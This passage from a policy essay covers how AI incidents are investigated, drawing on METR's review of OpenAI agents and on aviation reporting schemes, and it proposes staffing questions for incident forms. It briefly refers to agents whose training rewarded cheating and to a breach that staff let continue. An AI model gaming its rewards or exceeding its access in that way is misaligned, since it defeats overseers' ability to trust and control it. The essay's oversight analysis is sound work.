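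Investigators would begin with what the agents did, how they reasoned and which safeguards were active. They would then look for the cause of the behaviour, such as training runs that rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address that cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete records of the agents' work, search the training data and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

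"Root cause" here means the reason a model behaves as it does. None of the questions The Decoder reports is about management decisions, workload or experience. Investigators with access to staff could still learn about these subjects. For example, an engineer explaining why a training run rewarded cheating may mention that nobody had time to check it. But an interviewer who hasn't been assigned to examine the organization has little reason to follow up, and the company can object if they do.

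The scope that OpenAI and METR agreed on excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies, although both were in the proposal. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the resulting report was good but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

Arnold and Llerena's own questions for OpenAI come closer. They wanted to know how long it took to detect the breach and whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company. To answer the second question properly, OpenAI would have to explain why staff let the agents continue in June. Arnold and Llerena don't ask about staffing, but they want governments to have investigative powers because officials often can't tell which details they need until something has gone wrong.

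### An accident board or a confidential reporting scheme

Some people want to go further and copy the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which could compel Uber to cooperate after the crash in Tempe. A reader commenting on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for a neutral investigator with "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and for legislation if companies refuse. Such a board could have demanded the messages about the 27 June alert and decided for itself what to publish.

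Investigators' questions depend on their experience as well as their legal powers. The NTSB examined Uber's supervision in detail because it had long experience of accidents in which supervision mattered. A new AI board staffed entirely by machine-learning researchers might study models very well but overlook the on-call rota, much as the Scandinavian railway boards concentrated on what their investigators knew best. The AI board would also need specialists in organizations.

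An accident board can investigate only a few cases a year, but aviation also learns from the many small errors that never become accidents. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. Because NASA isn't the regulator, people can report without writing to the agency that might punish them. That agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, also waives certain penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

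On their form, pilots report their total flying hours, hours in the last 90 days and hours in that type of aircraft. This routinely records their experience without requiring them to admit that inexperience caused anything.

An AI version of the aviation reporting scheme could accept a report from an engineer who had ignored an alert after nine nights on call. But it would be difficult to hide the report's source. Thousands of aircraft fly similar routes, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a description of an unusual failure may identify the company and even the team. The scheme would probably have to publish patterns across many reports instead of individual accounts.

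### What a staffing field could ask

A company or regulator could adapt the pilots' form to software. The table below applies four possible questions to the hypothetical chatbot that leaked customers' addresses, and adds a figure for alerts.

| Question | Answer for the chatbot | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How long before the incident did the responsible team last merge, split, close or change manager? | Under three months | The change may not have affected this part of the system |
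| How long had the system's owner, and the person who approved the change, worked on it? | No owner; approver under one month | An experienced owner may have been away that week |
| What share of the team's approved posts were vacant, and how many people did it have a year earlier? | No team; six people a year earlier | A company that abolishes a post no longer has a vacancy |
| How many alerts did the engineer on call handle in the previous seven days, and how many is usual? | 12; usually ten | A low number may mean that the monitoring missed things |

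A manager can look up these facts in under an hour, and nobody has to decide whether they contributed to the incident. The second half of the third question matters after layoffs because eliminated posts don't count as vacancies. If Amazon had cut a team from ten people to six and eliminated the other four posts, the team would truthfully report no vacancies.

The fourth question would help investigators understand OpenAI's decision of 27 June. If the staff on call had handled 200 alerts that week, most of them harmless, an overloaded system would seem to explain their advice to let the test continue. Investigators would need another explanation if the staff had handled only three.

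Answering in ranges such as "under three months" gives people some protection. A regulator could also collect the answers separately from the incident description and publish only the totals.

### Objections to asking for more

The simplest objection to long incident forms is the work they take, because in the first days of an incident, the people who could fill them in are the ones trying to stop the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at the start and a thorough report afterwards, which would suit staffing questions well. Governments also need staff to handle the reports. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI office only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office could store long reports from the start, but it may not be able to do much with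 them.

Reporting tenure in ranges doesn't protect privacy on a small team. On a team of four, everyone knows who joined last month. Keeping the form from the public doesn't help if the newcomer's manager fills it in, and an engineer who expects to be listed as "under one month" may be less willing to approve changes or admit mistakes. A company could leave the tenure question blank for very small teams, but these may be the teams where losing one person does the most harm.

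Lawyers will worry about confidentiality. Even if a report is exempt from public-records requests, a court can still order the company to hand over its own copy, as Capital One had to do with Mandiant's report. Ezell and colleagues list uncertainty about liability among the reasons companies may avoid documenting incidents fully. Lawmakers could bar the use of staffing answers in civil suits, as they have with NTSB reports. Victims would reasonably object if this also shielded the underlying facts, so any such rule should still let them obtain the rota and personnel records.

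The most serious risk of adding questions is that companies will report fewer incidents. Companies first decide for themselves whether an incident meets the legal definition, and one that expects awkward questions has more reason to decide that it doesn't. Disclosure is already patchy. Mountain View Voice reported that only three of 13 companies in one study regularly carried out incident reports. Arnold and Llerena argue that light reporting requirements make it reasonable to cover a wider range of incidents. Four short questions are easier to defend than forty because each added question makes the requirements heavier and weakens the case for wide coverage.

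Companies could also tailor their answers to look good. If regulators treat a missing owner as a bad sign, a manager can assign every system to someone who has never worked on it. Asking how long the owner has worked on the system makes this harder, and an investigator could check the answer against the code's edit history.
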